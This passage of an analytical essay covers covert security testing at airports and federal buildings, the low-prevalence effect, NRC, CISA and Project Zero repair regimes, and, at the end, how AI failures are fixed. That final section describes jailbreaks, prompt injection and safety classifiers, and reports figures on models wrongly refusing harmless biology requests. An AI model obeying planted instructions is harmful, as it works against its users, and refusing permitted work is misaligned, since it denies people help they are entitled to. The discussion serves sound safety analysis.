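All three are faults in the screener. None of them fits if the machine could not detect the item or the written procedure was poor. Security Operations had some excuse for leaving these causes out, because testing the equipment was Inspection's job, but a single failure can involve both the equipment and the screener. If a cluttered bag produces an X-ray image that few people could read in the time they have, the failure may be recorded only as poor screener skills.

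Headquarters testers may also have skewed the records by picking one cause by default. GAO found that in fiscal year 2017 testers chose one cause, which TSA does not disclose, more often than the others. Screeners may have failed mostly for that reason, but the testers' online exercises did not explain how to choose a cause, and the training material for headquarters testers said the choice could be subjective.

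Each cause of failure needs a different repair. Suppose a screener skips part of a pat-down or does it badly. A screener who doesn't know the step needs instruction, and one who does it clumsily needs practice. If the screener can do the step but leaves it out, a supervisor has to find out why, and the reason may be a long queue.

At federal buildings, FPS had an even vaguer category. In its records of covert tests from 2020 to 2023, staff gave "human factor" as the cause in more than 80 percent of cases, according to GAO. They blamed training, process or technique in about 15 percent, equipment in 1 percent, and policy or the guards' written orders in 0.4 percent. (GAO gives these as shares of the 488 records it reviewed, although guards failed only about half of those tests, so staff may have entered causes for some tests that guards passed.)

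GAO read the written accounts and found more specific causes for several "human factor" cases: equipment problems, guards doing the second, closer search badly, and guards finding the item but not notifying anyone. FPS officials agreed that the category was too broad to show what would prevent the next failure.

The retraining was just as imprecise. Some guards who had missed a mock bomb took a course on detecting explosives, some took an unrelated one on screening sensitive areas of the body, and some repeated the whole course on prohibited items. FPS let the guard companies choose the course. FPS officials said a company might send a guard to the whole prohibited-items course simply because one was already scheduled.

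FPS also had trouble checking whether a guard had the right training. It had spent about $27 million on an electronic system that was supposed to show which guards were on duty and what qualifications they had. When GAO finished its own covert tests in 2024, FPS officials could not use the system for either purpose and still relied on paper records. An agency can't tell whether more training will help a guard if it doesn't know what the guard has already learned.

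### Why people miss what they rarely see

Even a screener who knows the procedure and can recognise a gun may miss one because guns are so rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence means the share of searches with something to find.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the pictures did. When tools were rare, they also gave up sooner on pictures without one. Wolfe's group repeated the experiment in 2007 with X-ray images of luggage and got a similar result.

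Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe gave mammogram readers the same cancers twice, once among their ordinary clinical cases and once in a set where cancer was common. The readers missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent in the set where cancer was common, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

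| Searchers | Target common | Target rare |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers looking for tools in photographs | 7% missed (in 50% of pictures) | 30% missed (in 1%) |
| Volunteers looking at X-rays of bags | 20% missed (in 50% of bags) | 46% missed (in 2%) |
| Professional mammogram readers | 12% missed (high-frequency set) | 30% missed (ordinary clinical work) |
| Players of a phone game about airport screening | 8% missed (items above 1%) | 73% missed (items below 0.15%) |

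The phone-game figures come from the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. They cover much rarer items than most laboratory studies. But the rare and common items were different objects, so some of the gap in detection may be because the rare ones were harder to recognise.

The closest evidence on airport staff comes from *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, in which Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested 125 new TSA screeners in five blocks of searches. Targets appeared in half the bags in the fourth block and in at most 5 percent of the bags in the others. Hopkin reported in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the screeners detected targets better when targets were more common, and that the improvement carried over into the last block, when targets were rare again.

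Not every experiment has found that people miss rare targets more often. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, neither experts nor novices missed more of the rarer lesions, perhaps because the task was easy. An early objection was that searchers see the target but answer "no" too quickly out of habit. People did catch such mistakes when experimenters let them correct their last answer. Haste can't be the whole explanation, though, because the effect remained in later work that forced people to wait before answering.

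Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no decisions, helps to explain why retraining may not fix this. It separates two things:

- Sensitivity, or *d′*, is how well a searcher can tell a bag with a weapon from one without.
- The criterion, or *c*, is how much evidence the searcher wants before answering "yes".

If *H* is the share of weapons that the searcher reports and *F* is the share of harmless bags that the searcher reports, then *d′ = z(H) − z(F)* and *c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]*, where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Teaching screeners what bombs look like should raise *d′*, but the rarity of weapons mainly changes *c*.

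*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers' criterion, meaning how much evidence they needed before reporting a target, rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, which is a very large effect. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, showed no reliable change. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

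The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons came with usable data. Searchers also shifted further when the experimenters told them after every picture whether they had been right. Screeners seldom learn what they missed, so the effect may be smaller for them than in the experiments. But targets appeared 2 to 5 percent of the time in most experiments, and bombs in luggage are far rarer, which could make the effect larger.

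The effect probably explains only part of the covert-test failures. It concerns searching by eye, so it applies more clearly to reading an X-ray screen than to a pat-down. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites the leaked 2015 result as the miss rate of baggage screeners, but those tests also covered body scanners and the searches that followed their alarms. The 2015 failure rate was also far above the miss rates of 30 to 46 percent in the laboratory studies with the rarest targets, so rarity alone is unlikely to account for it.

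Retraining can disappoint because threats turn up every few minutes in a classroom, while almost every bag at a checkpoint is harmless. A screener can do well in training, return to work, and start missing threats again without having forgotten anything.

### Remedies that failed and one that helped

Researchers have tried many ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, and most did not work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. An eye tracker that showed people which parts of the picture they had not looked at did not make them search more thoroughly. Filming the searchers improved detection overall but did not change the gap between rare and common targets. Showing half of the picture at a time did not help either. Adding a second searcher helped in some experiments but not others, and would be expensive at every checkpoint.

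The effect disappeared when experimenters asked people which object looked most like a target, instead of whether a target was present. But people then pick out a suspect in every bag, even those with no target. When another team also asked whether the suspect was really a target, the effect came back.

The most promising remedy is to show people more targets. In 2007 Wolfe's group inserted bursts of searches with frequent targets and told the searchers how they had done. Detection of rare targets rose, but so did false alarms. Becker and colleagues compared a similar burst with 50 extra targets scattered through the session. Their 102 students looked for a T among Ls, and 10 percent of the ordinary searches contained one. Both methods raised detection, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent.

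Airports in many countries already do something similar. Threat Image Projection adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag and tells the screener afterwards that it was artificial. Airports mainly use the system for training and monitoring, but it may also help screeners find real weapons by making weapons seem more common.

That benefit may not extend to unfamiliar weapons. In a second experiment, Becker and colleagues asked people to look for either a T or an O and varied which letter appeared in the extra searches. The more often a letter appeared there, the more people improved at finding it. Eye tracking suggested that they had learned to look towards its features rather than to inspect more of the picture. Ordinary practice had a similar limit in an earlier experiment with simulated luggage. People got better at finding knives over five sessions, but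 did worse when the experimenters introduced unfamiliar knives.

A screener who sees hundreds of artificial images of pistols may therefore get better at finding pistols but no better at finding a bomb built into a laptop. Agencies would have to keep adding pictures of the devices their red teams invent, so the red teams' findings would have to reach whoever chooses the pictures.

Motivation may matter too. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that both methods helped. False feedback can mean telling people they missed targets that were never there, which would be hard to keep up in a real workforce. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did no better than having two people read each scan.

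### What TSA changed after June 2015

TSA's response to the 2015 tests went well beyond the individual screeners who had failed. Jeh Johnson, then homeland security secretary, replaced the agency's acting head, Melvin Carraway, on the day the failure rate leaked. He had already ordered TSA to revise its procedures, retrain its screeners and re-examine the type of equipment involved. Peter Neffenger, a Coast Guard vice admiral, took over the agency in July.

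That autumn, Neffenger told Congress that more training would not be enough. He said a review had found that screeners had the knowledge and skill to do the job, based on their annual assessments, and that the body scanners were not the main problem either. He said TSA had focused too much on moving passengers through quickly and too little on finding threats.

If the review was right, most of the 2015 failures would have belonged under "value", the cause that a training course is least likely to fix. That would also explain how staff could pass their assessments and fail the covert tests, since screeners know when they are being assessed and have no line of passengers waiting. But the evidence behind the review is not public, and a new agency head has reasons to defend both his staff and his expensive machines.

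TSA retrained its front-line screeners anyway, and in January 2016 it began sending new ones to a central academy in Georgia. It also cut back on giving lighter PreCheck screening to passengers it had not vetted. Roth said in November 2015 that the department had already made significant changes to TSA's leadership, operations, training and policy, but that he could not discuss most of them in public.

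The inspector general's 2017 covert tests, which followed the new leadership and the mass retraining, again found weaknesses in staff, equipment and procedures. If the anonymously reported failure rate of about 80 percent is roughly right, the repairs had not made the checkpoints reliable.

But the round of tests can't show which repairs failed, or whether any worked only at first. Some of the retrained screeners had presumably left by then, and the testers may have tried scenarios that the new procedures didn't cover.

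### A repair that did raise detection

TSA had a better result with carry-on bags, where it started from a more precise diagnosis. Security Operations analysed failures from its own tests, Inspection's tests and the inspector general's, and found that X-ray operators had trouble deciding whether certain kinds of object were dangerous. The images took too much time and mental effort to interpret, so the operators kept missing threats.

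More training might have helped the operators a little, but TSA instead made the X-ray image easier to read. Under its Enhanced Accessible Property Screening procedures, passengers had to take electronics larger than a mobile phone out of their bags and put them in bins. Officers also advised them to take out organic materials, which can look like explosives on an X-ray. Screeners received more specific rules for searching bags by hand.

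TSA tried the procedures at numerous airports in January 2016. According to TSA documents that GAO reviewed, screeners in the pilot got better at detecting both organic and inorganic objects. TSA also used the trials to see whether checkpoints could keep up the new procedures without becoming inefficient. By September 2018 it had written them into its standard instructions, trained its staff and introduced them nationwide. (GAO dates the development of the procedures to 2017 in one passage, although the pilot came earlier, so TSA may have still been revising them.)

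In signal detection terms, less clutter should raise *d′*. An operator with a clearer image can find more bombs without becoming more suspicious of every bag. The repair also doesn't depend much on operators remembering a course, because the laptop is in the bin whether or not they are paying close attention.

This is the clearest public case of a covert-test failure leading to a repair that improved detection, but the evidence is limited. TSA has not published the size of the improvement. Screeners in a pilot know they are trying something new and may work harder for a while. GAO did not report whether detection stayed higher after the procedures were introduced nationally. The 2017 covert tests can't settle that question, because the inspector general reported on them a year before GAO confirmed that the procedures were in use everywhere.

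GAO noted that the analysis was a one-off. Security Operations collected details of every failure but had no standard process for analyzing them across all airports. Its officials agreed that doing so would be useful but said they lacked the resources. The office's monthly reports to airports showed which steps screeners failed most often and did not explain why.

### Queues, shortages and guard contracts

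Screeners could find more weapons by searching more bags, but someone would have to open each extra bag while other passengers wait. Suppose, as an invented example, that screeners have a *d′* of 2.5 and miss 30 percent of weapons, the same share of rare targets that volunteers missed in the 2005 experiment. They would wrongly flag about 24 of every 1,000 harmless bags. If they became suspicious enough to miss only 7 percent, they would wrongly flag about 153.

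Small delays also add up. Ten extra seconds for each of a million passengers comes to almost 2,800 hours. In the spring of 2016, less than a year after Neffenger took over, long queues at large airports made national news, and TSA came under pressure to speed up. Managers hear about queues immediately, but they usually don't find out about a missed weapon unless the passenger was a tester.

At federal buildings, the pressure comes from a shortage of guards. FPS pays private companies almost $1.7 billion a year for about 13,000 guards. The Social Security Administration told GAO that offices had closed for several hours or a whole day 510 times over three fiscal years because guards were missing. The IRS had closed 30 of its help centres for a full day since fiscal year 2022.

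A guard company that takes someone off duty for a well-chosen course may have to find a replacement or leave the post empty. People notice an empty post immediately, but they may never see the benefit of the course. Putting the guard into the next scheduled class is cheaper and still produces a training record. High turnover also makes careful training less attractive, because the guard may leave soon after the company pays for it.

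In August 2023, FPS tried to correct this by requiring its officials to approve the company's plan for each guard who fails a covert test. GAO's figures end a month later, too soon to show whether the rule helped. FPS is itself short of staff, and a 2024 inspector general's report found that FPS officials often skipped required inspections after finding a problem with a guard, according to Government Executive's *Oversight of contract security guards at federal buildings*.

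In March 2025 GAO recommended that FPS record a specific cause for every failed test, tell guard companies which training suits which cause, and regularly analyse the results. DHS agreed. That September the House voted 402 to 0 for H.R. 3425. The bill would require FPS to standardise how it collects and analyses test results, and would make guard companies retrain anyone who fails.

The two requirements depend on each other. Compulsory retraining would stop companies from ignoring a failure, but it would help only if the guard was the problem. If a guard missed a knife because the X-ray machine was faulty, the company could retrain the guard, as required, and leave the machine as it was. The analysis would have to come first, and it would need better categories than "human factor".

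### The case for leaving some weaknesses alone

Some critics of aviation security would say that some weaknesses are not worth repairing. DHS itself defines risk by the likelihood of an attack, the chance that it succeeds and the harm it would do, so the expected yearly benefit of a repair is *p × ΔV × L*, where *p* is the number of attempted attacks a year, *ΔV* is how much the repair lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *L* is the loss from a successful attack. If the repair costs more than that, the money would do more good elsewhere.

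Mark Stewart, an engineer, and John Mueller, a political scientist, applied this reasoning to TSA's body scanners in a 2011 cost-benefit analysis. They put the cost at $1.2 billion a year, the loss from a successful attack at $2 billion to $50 billion, and the reduction in risk at 5 to 10 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, the scanners save about $1.95 billion per attempted attack, so they pay for themselves only if terrorists try to bomb a plane from a US airport more than about once every two years.

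Layered defence strengthens the argument. If the checkpoint misses 80 percent of bombs and everything else, from intelligence work to other passengers, would stop half of the remaining attacks, attackers succeed 40 percent of the time. Cutting the checkpoint's miss rate by 20 points, to 60 percent, lowers their success rate by only 10 points, to 30 percent. An imperfect checkpoint may also deter attackers, since a group with one bomb and one volunteer might not accept even a 20 percent chance of losing both.

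The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. A person unknown to the intelligence services also gets past the watch lists and may qualify for ordinary screening, so several layers can fail together. Deterrence depends on what attackers believe, and a published failure rate of 96 percent gives them reason to be confident. Attackers can also choose their method after learning where the weakness is, so *p* for that weakness is not fixed. A low number of past attempts may be reassuring about the overall threat, but those attempts are weak evidence of how likely attackers are to exploit a weakness that has just been in the news.

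Stewart and Mueller's result also concerns the cost of the whole scanner programme. Repairing a scanner that TSA already owns, or changing what passengers take out of their bags, may cost far less. For example, a repair might cost $10 million a year and lower an attack's chance of success by one percentage point. If a successful attack caused a loss of $26 billion, the midpoint of their range, that repair would be worth the money if attacks were attempted more than once every 26 years.

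The same calculation applies to retraining. If a course doesn't change detection, *ΔV* is zero and the course is a waste, however cheap it was or however many screeners attended. An agency that wants to defend either a repair or a decision not to make one needs an estimate of *ΔV*, ideally from a retest.

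## Where test findings do get repaired

A few organisations no longer rely on the goodwill of whoever has to make a repair. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stages mock attacks on nuclear power plants and can order a plant to shut down. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which, like TSA, is part of DHS, sets deadlines for federal agencies to fix software flaws that attackers are already using. Project Zero, a research team at Google, looks for flaws in widely used software and publishes them after 90 days, even if the maker hasn't fixed them.

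### Mock attacks on nuclear power plants

Every three years the NRC tests each plant's guards with a "force-on-force" inspection, which normally consists of two mock attacks. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, says that inspectors first walk around the site, learn where the guards would stand, and play through attacks on a model of the plant. They then write scenarios aimed at possible weak points, with help from members of the US Special Operations Command.

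In the exercise, a mock adversary force tries to reach a "target set" and simulate destroying it. A target set is safety equipment whose combined loss would probably damage the reactor core or drain coolant from the spent fuel pool. Both sides use simulated weapons, and a separate group of guards keeps protecting the plant.

In 2025 the NRC completed 33 exercises, nearly all of them at power plants. The defence was effective in 30 and ineffective in 2. In the remaining exercise, which the NRC rated "marginal", the attackers reached part of a target set before the guards stopped them. From 2018 to 2025 the defence was ineffective in eight exercises, and never more than two in a year.

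When the attackers win, the plant's owner has to correct the weakness. According to NucNet, the NRC makes sure the owner either does so immediately or puts "compensatory measures" in place. These are temporary protections, such as an extra guard, used while the owner works on a permanent repair. The NRC's report gives no deadline for the permanent repair, but the agency can issue a notice of violation, fine the owner, send more inspectors or suspend the plant's licence. The DHS inspector general can only write to TSA again.

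In practice, the NRC has been lenient with plants that failed exercises. It rates security findings by colour, from Green for very low significance to Red for high. All eight failed exercises led to Green findings, on which the NRC takes no further action once the owner has corrected the problem. This low rating is surprising for a failed exercise. The details might justify it, but the NRC withholds them so that real attackers can't use them. The threat of a shutdown may still motivate owners, although the NRC has either not needed it or chosen not to use it after any failed exercise since 2018.

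The public figures also don't show whether a particular repair worked. The NRC holds its next exercise at the same plant about three years later. Inspectors read earlier inspection reports when they write the scenarios for an exercise, so they can retest an old weakness, but the NRC does not publish whether they did or what the result was.

The most serious criticism is that the plant's owner knows the attack is coming, because inspectors tour the site first and the owner must supply a second set of guards for the exercise. Surprising armed guards with a mock assault could get somebody killed, but the warning also gives owners time to prepare. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC, describes an earlier version of the programme in its post *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*. By 1998, mock attackers had achieved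 a simulated meltdown at 27 of the 57 plants tested, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand. The group says the industry responded by pressing the NRC to end the programme, and that the NRC eventually did.

The failure rate was 47 percent of plants in the 1990s and 6 percent of exercises in 2025. With 2 failures in 33 exercises, the exact 95 percent interval for 2025 runs from about 1 to 20 percent, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. Plants may have become much better at defeating an announced attack. The mock attackers' task may also have been easier or harder in the 1990s than in 2025, but outsiders can't check because the scenarios are secret.

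Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents* compared the plants' 2014 record, one failure in 23 exercises, with the leaked 2015 airport result. The comparison favors the plants because an airport screener has to notice one hidden object among thousands of harmless bags on an ordinary day, while a guard in a force-on-force exercise is waiting for armed attackers. The nuclear result is better read as a rough upper limit on how well the guards would do without warning, like the result of an airport test that screeners knew about in advance.

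The tests will depend even more on the plants after the 2026–2028 round, when the NRC plans to stop running its own attacks and instead watch a single exercise that the plant conducts. The change follows a 2024 law and a 2025 executive order that required the agency to become more efficient, and the NRC says the new exercises will focus on plants finding their own deficiencies. TSA's experience is a warning, because screeners did better in tests that their own airports organised than in tests by visiting teams.

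### Deadlines for software flaws that attackers use

CISA publishes a list called the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog. It adds a flaw if the flaw has a standard identification number, attackers have used it, and a remedy exists, according to Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?*. The remedy is usually a patch, an update from the software's maker. A CISA study cited by the security rating company Bitsight (2024) found that attackers had used fewer than 4 percent of known flaws. Agencies can therefore use the list to see which small part of a large backlog to fix first.

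CISA's 2021 binding order, *BOD 22-01*, gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to fix most newly listed flaws and six months to fix those with an identification number from before 2021. Each agency was responsible for the flaws on its own systems, so no committee had to assign them. SecurityWeek notes that agencies had to report their progress but that the order did not penalise missed deadlines.

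On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) announced a replacement, partly because AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attacks on people who haven't installed it. The new order sets the deadline according to four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the affected system over the internet?
- Is the flaw on the list?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- How much control would a successful attacker gain?

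An agency has three days to fix a flaw that is the worst case on all four criteria, though three of the four are enough according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). In the most severe cases, it must also look for signs that somebody broke in before the repair, because a patch generally doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside (ExecutiveGov, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting these deadlines. CISA has already demanded similar speed in an emergency. On Tuesday 27 October, it gave agencies until that Thursday to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

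The order also lets agencies postpone most repairs. At one agency that CISA studied, 1 percent of the flaws would need a repair within three days and more than 60 percent could wait for the next system upgrade. A flaw moves up in priority if attackers start to use it. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) accepts CISA's reasoning but points out that a class of known flaws in government systems now has no fixed repair date. Unlike the TSA findings, which sat for months without an owner, these flaws are postponed under a rule that CISA set and explained in advance, so an auditor can check whether an agency followed it.

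CISA can also check whether agencies have fixed their flaws. Agencies' systems automatically report flaws to a shared dashboard, and agencies that can't report automatically must file a report every two weeks. CISA also scans their internet-facing systems. Unlike a covert test at a checkpoint, a scan costs almost nothing to repeat every day.

### How many of those flaws get fixed

The newest figures, from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, cover organisations in general rather than federal agencies alone. They show that organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, and that the median time to a full fix rose to 43 days. According to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, CISA officials cited these numbers when they introduced the new order and wrote that AI was vastly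 increasing the pace at which people discover flaws.

For federal agencies, the best independent evidence is Bitsight's 2024 study. It found that organisations missed 60 percent of CISA's deadlines, and that federal agencies were 56 percent more likely than others to meet them. If the others met about 40 percent, the agencies met roughly 62 percent. This is only an estimate from two rounded figures, but it suggests that agencies still missed more than a third of their deadlines.

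CISA's own figures look better. In 2023 a CISA official said that the share of listed flaws left exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72 percent at federal agencies, and that agencies had fixed more than 7 million instances that year (The Record). The number of repairs is hard to interpret without knowing how many instances remained unfixed, and the percentage does not show how many deadlines agencies met.

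Bitsight's comparison of agencies with other organisations is useful because the flaws and the patches were the same. The deadlines were binding for agencies but only advisory for the other organisations. CISA could monitor whether agencies met the deadlines, and agencies made more repairs on time even though there were no penalties. However, agencies also had CISA's scans and technical help, so the deadlines can't explain the whole difference.

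Bitsight also found that organisations fixed listed flaws 3.5 times faster than unlisted ones, with a median of 174 days for the listed flaws (The Record). This is weaker evidence that the list works. CISA lists a flaw only if a remedy exists, while some unlisted flaws may have none. Many organisations would also hurry to fix a flaw that criminals were using whether or not CISA listed it. Listing went with much faster repair of critical flaws but made almost no difference to those of medium severity. (Bitsight's 174 days and Verizon's 43 come from different data, so they do not show that repair became four times faster.)

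Nobody yet knows whether agencies can meet the three-day deadline. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said they should be able to, and that CISA had decided against a 24-hour deadline for that reason. Federal deadlines had previously averaged two to three weeks. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the list, wrote that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could patch so quickly, Federal News Network reported. Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, a legal commentary, calls the timelines close to unrealistic and notes that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch.

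### Publication after 90 days

An agency can't install a patch until the software's maker has written it, and Project Zero puts pressure on makers to do so. Its researchers send the maker a detailed description of a flaw, and the maker then has 90 days to release a patch. If it does, Project Zero waits another 30 days so that users can install the patch, then publishes the details. Otherwise it publishes them on day 90, according to Google Project Zero (2019). A maker that is almost ready can ask for 14 more days.

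Google has no legal power over other software companies. The penalty for missing the deadline is that customers and attackers learn about the flaw.

Makers usually meet Project Zero's 90-day deadline. According to figures quoted in AskWoody's *Google Project Zero*, the team counted 1,434 flaws over about four and a half years to 2019. Makers fixed 1,224 of them (85 percent) within 90 days and another 174 within a 14-day extension. Project Zero published the other 36 without a patch. The team's headline figure of 97.5 percent fixed on time includes the extensions.

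A later count by Schoen (2022), a member of the team, covers 376 flaws reported from 2019 to 2021. Makers had fixed 93.4 percent and declined to fix 3.7 percent. The other 2.9 percent were still unfixed, and most of those had passed the deadline. The 93.4 percent includes flaws fixed at any time, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier 97.5 percent. In 2021 makers missed the deadline at most once, although 14 percent of the flaws needed the extension (Security Affairs' *Organizations are addressing zero-day vulnerabilities more quickly, says Google*).

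These figures are much better than any public figures on airport checkpoints, but there is no comparison group, so the same companies might have fixed most of the flaws without a deadline. Google (2015) reported improvement in the team's early months. Of the 154 flaws fixed by February 2015, 85 percent had met the deadline, compared with 95 percent of those both reported and fixed after 1 October 2014. But flaws in the second group had to be fixed within about five months to be counted, which excludes the slowest repairs and makes the result look better.

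Project Zero also tries to prevent narrow repairs. In January 2020 it began giving every maker the full 90 days before publication, even if a patch came out sooner. One reason was concern that some companies were "papering over the cracks", as ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* puts it. If a patch is incomplete, the researchers add the details to the existing report, which may already be public, and the maker gets no new deadline (Willis, 2020). A company that blocks only the exact attack in the report therefore risks having a way around its patch published immediately. An agency that fixes only the scenario its testers used faces no comparable consequence.

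The main objection to the deadline is that it can harm blameless users. When Project Zero publishes an unpatched flaw, attackers get a detailed description of it, while users may be able to protect themselves only by not using the product. This happened in 2018 with a flaw in Microsoft's Edge browser that Microsoft had not fixed within 90 days. The counterargument is that attackers may already know about the flaw, and that without a credible deadline a company could leave its users exposed for years. The policy's harm is visible in the 36 unpatched flaws, but it is much harder to count the flaws that companies would have left open without it.

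Critics also object to applying one deadline to very different repairs. Google said in 2015 that it had adjusted the policy after outside feedback on unusual cases, and the 14-day extension makes the deadline less rigid. But a flaw in a phone's hardware may still take longer to fix than one in a web page, however hard the company works.

Google's own interests are another problem. It competes with Microsoft and Apple, which received almost half of the reports from 2019 to 2021. The team also reports on its own employer, whose products accounted for 16 percent. But Google both chose which products to examine and judged whether the policy worked. CyberScoop cautioned that the results reflect what Google's researchers decided to pursue. The results also may not hold for small companies with few programmers.

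In July 2025 the team began a trial of announcing each flaw about a week after reporting it to the maker. The announcement names the maker, the product and the date the 90 days run out, but gives no technical details (Willis, 2025). This lets customers ask the maker about the repair before the deadline, but it also tells attackers which product is worth examining. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, had "mixed feelings" about the change (Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, 2025).

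### Which differences could explain the results

| | NRC | CISA | Project Zero | TSA's internal process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | No fixed number of days made public, but temporary protection in the meantime | Usually two weeks under the 2021 order, three days for the worst flaws under the new one | 90 days, sometimes 14 more | None in 2018, and since 2019 60 days to name an owner and make a plan |
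| Owner | The plant's owner | The agency that uses the software | The software's maker | An office that a review group chooses |
| Penalty | Up to fines and shutdown, but only Green findings after failed exercises since 2018 | None under the 2021 order | Publication of the unrepaired flaw | None made public, but missed milestones go to TSA's leaders |
| Retest | Another exercise about three years later | Frequent automatic scans | No fixed retest, but incomplete patches go into the report | Optional |
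| Publication | Totals but no details | List of flaws | Full technical details | Results classified |

The clearest difference is that the NRC, CISA and Project Zero already know who has to fix a problem when they find it, whereas TSA had to work this out for each finding. Naming owners in advance for scanners, procedures and training would take little effort and would probably make repairs start sooner, but it wouldn't ensure that the repairs worked.

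Deadlines probably help too, as long as somebody outside the responsible office can see who misses them. Federal agencies met more of CISA's deadlines than other organisations did, although CISA's order had no penalties. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025), a review of research on patching, describes a study in which software makers responded faster when an official body disclosed the flaw. This suggests that it matters who is asking, but researchers did not vary the deadline and the monitoring separately in any of these cases.

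The evidence for harsh penalties is weaker. The NRC has the strongest powers, but for years it has not used the severe ones after a failed exercise, so its record can't show whether plants would behave differently if it lacked them. Project Zero always combines its deadline with the threat of publication, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributes.

TSA could not safely make the same threat, because replacing scanners can take far longer than writing a patch. It could instead copy the NRC and publish totals, such as the number of findings past their deadline, without giving details.

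The largest difference may be what has to be repaired. Once a programmer has corrected a flaw, every computer with the patch gets the same correction, which keeps working however busy people are. A new airport procedure has to reach checkpoints across the country, and screeners then have to carry it out correctly on every shift. Software repair also becomes much less reliable when many people have to take part. Makers fixed more than 90 percent of the flaws that Project Zero reported, while organisations fully fixed only about a quarter of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025. The two groups of flaws are different, but part of the gap is probably because one company can write a patch, while thousands of organisations have to install it.

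Of these three systems, only the nuclear exercises test guards, and they are a poor guide to ordinary vigilance because they are announced in advance. So none of the three shows that deadlines or penalties can keep people alert for a threat they almost never see. The three systems are more relevant to the technical part of TSA's problem. A fault in a body scanner's software can be assigned to someone with a due date, and the repair can be checked with a test that gives the same result every time. The task of correcting hurried pat-downs can also be assigned with a due date, but a supervisor would have to keep checking long after the retraining was over.

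## How failures found in AI models are repaired, and why they return

AI models are easier to repair and retest than checkpoints. A company that runs a model on its own servers can repair it once, and every user gets the new version. Retests are also cheap, and developers can automate them. Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for weaknesses, according to its safety report for the model, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

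Attackers also benefit from the copies of a model being identical. A jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to do what its developer forbids, should work on every copy if it works on one. By contrast, a smuggler who finds a careless screener at one airport may meet a careful one at the next. A universal jailbreak works on most forbidden requests in a field, such as biological weapons.

Models are also harder to repair than most software. A programmer can usually find the faulty lines in an ordinary program and correct them. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and developers can rarely say which of them cause a given failure, so they train the model further or put controls around it.

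### The available repairs

AI models have too many failures to repair one by one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports that a single exercise on AI agents, run with a partner company, identified 62,000 vulnerabilities. A useful repair therefore has to stop attacks that nobody has tried yet, preferably without making the model refuse many harmless requests.

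Developers can also change the model itself by collecting examples of the failure and training the model to respond properly to them. This can improve its responses to similar requests, but may not help much with less similar ones. OpenAI tests its models against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. GPT-5.4 scored 99.8 percent against known attacks that came through connected services, but only 69.7 percent against stronger attacks through search and other tools. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, scored 91 percent against the stronger attacks.

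Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can make it refuse harmless ones too. OpenAI's results on difficult biology questions show how both errors, answering dangerous requests and refusing harmless ones, have changed across four models.

| Model | Unsafe answers to the most severe requests | Harmless requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10.0% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 30.4% |
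| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 1.1% |

GPT-5.4 gave far fewer unsafe answers than GPT-5.2 but wrongly refused twice as many harmless requests. OpenAI then reduced the wrongful refusals, and unsafe answers rose slightly. OpenAI tested the models on hard cases and without their other safeguards, so ordinary users would see much lower rates of both errors.

Classifiers are separate programs that read the user's request, the model's answer or both, and block what looks dangerous. The developer can update a classifier without retraining the model. Because a classifier checks the content, it can stop an attack that wasn't in its training data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a study by the AI developer Anthropic, found that the company's classifiers remained effective against new attack strategies in automated tests. But a classifier trained to spot weapons chemistry won't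 block requests for help with fraud.

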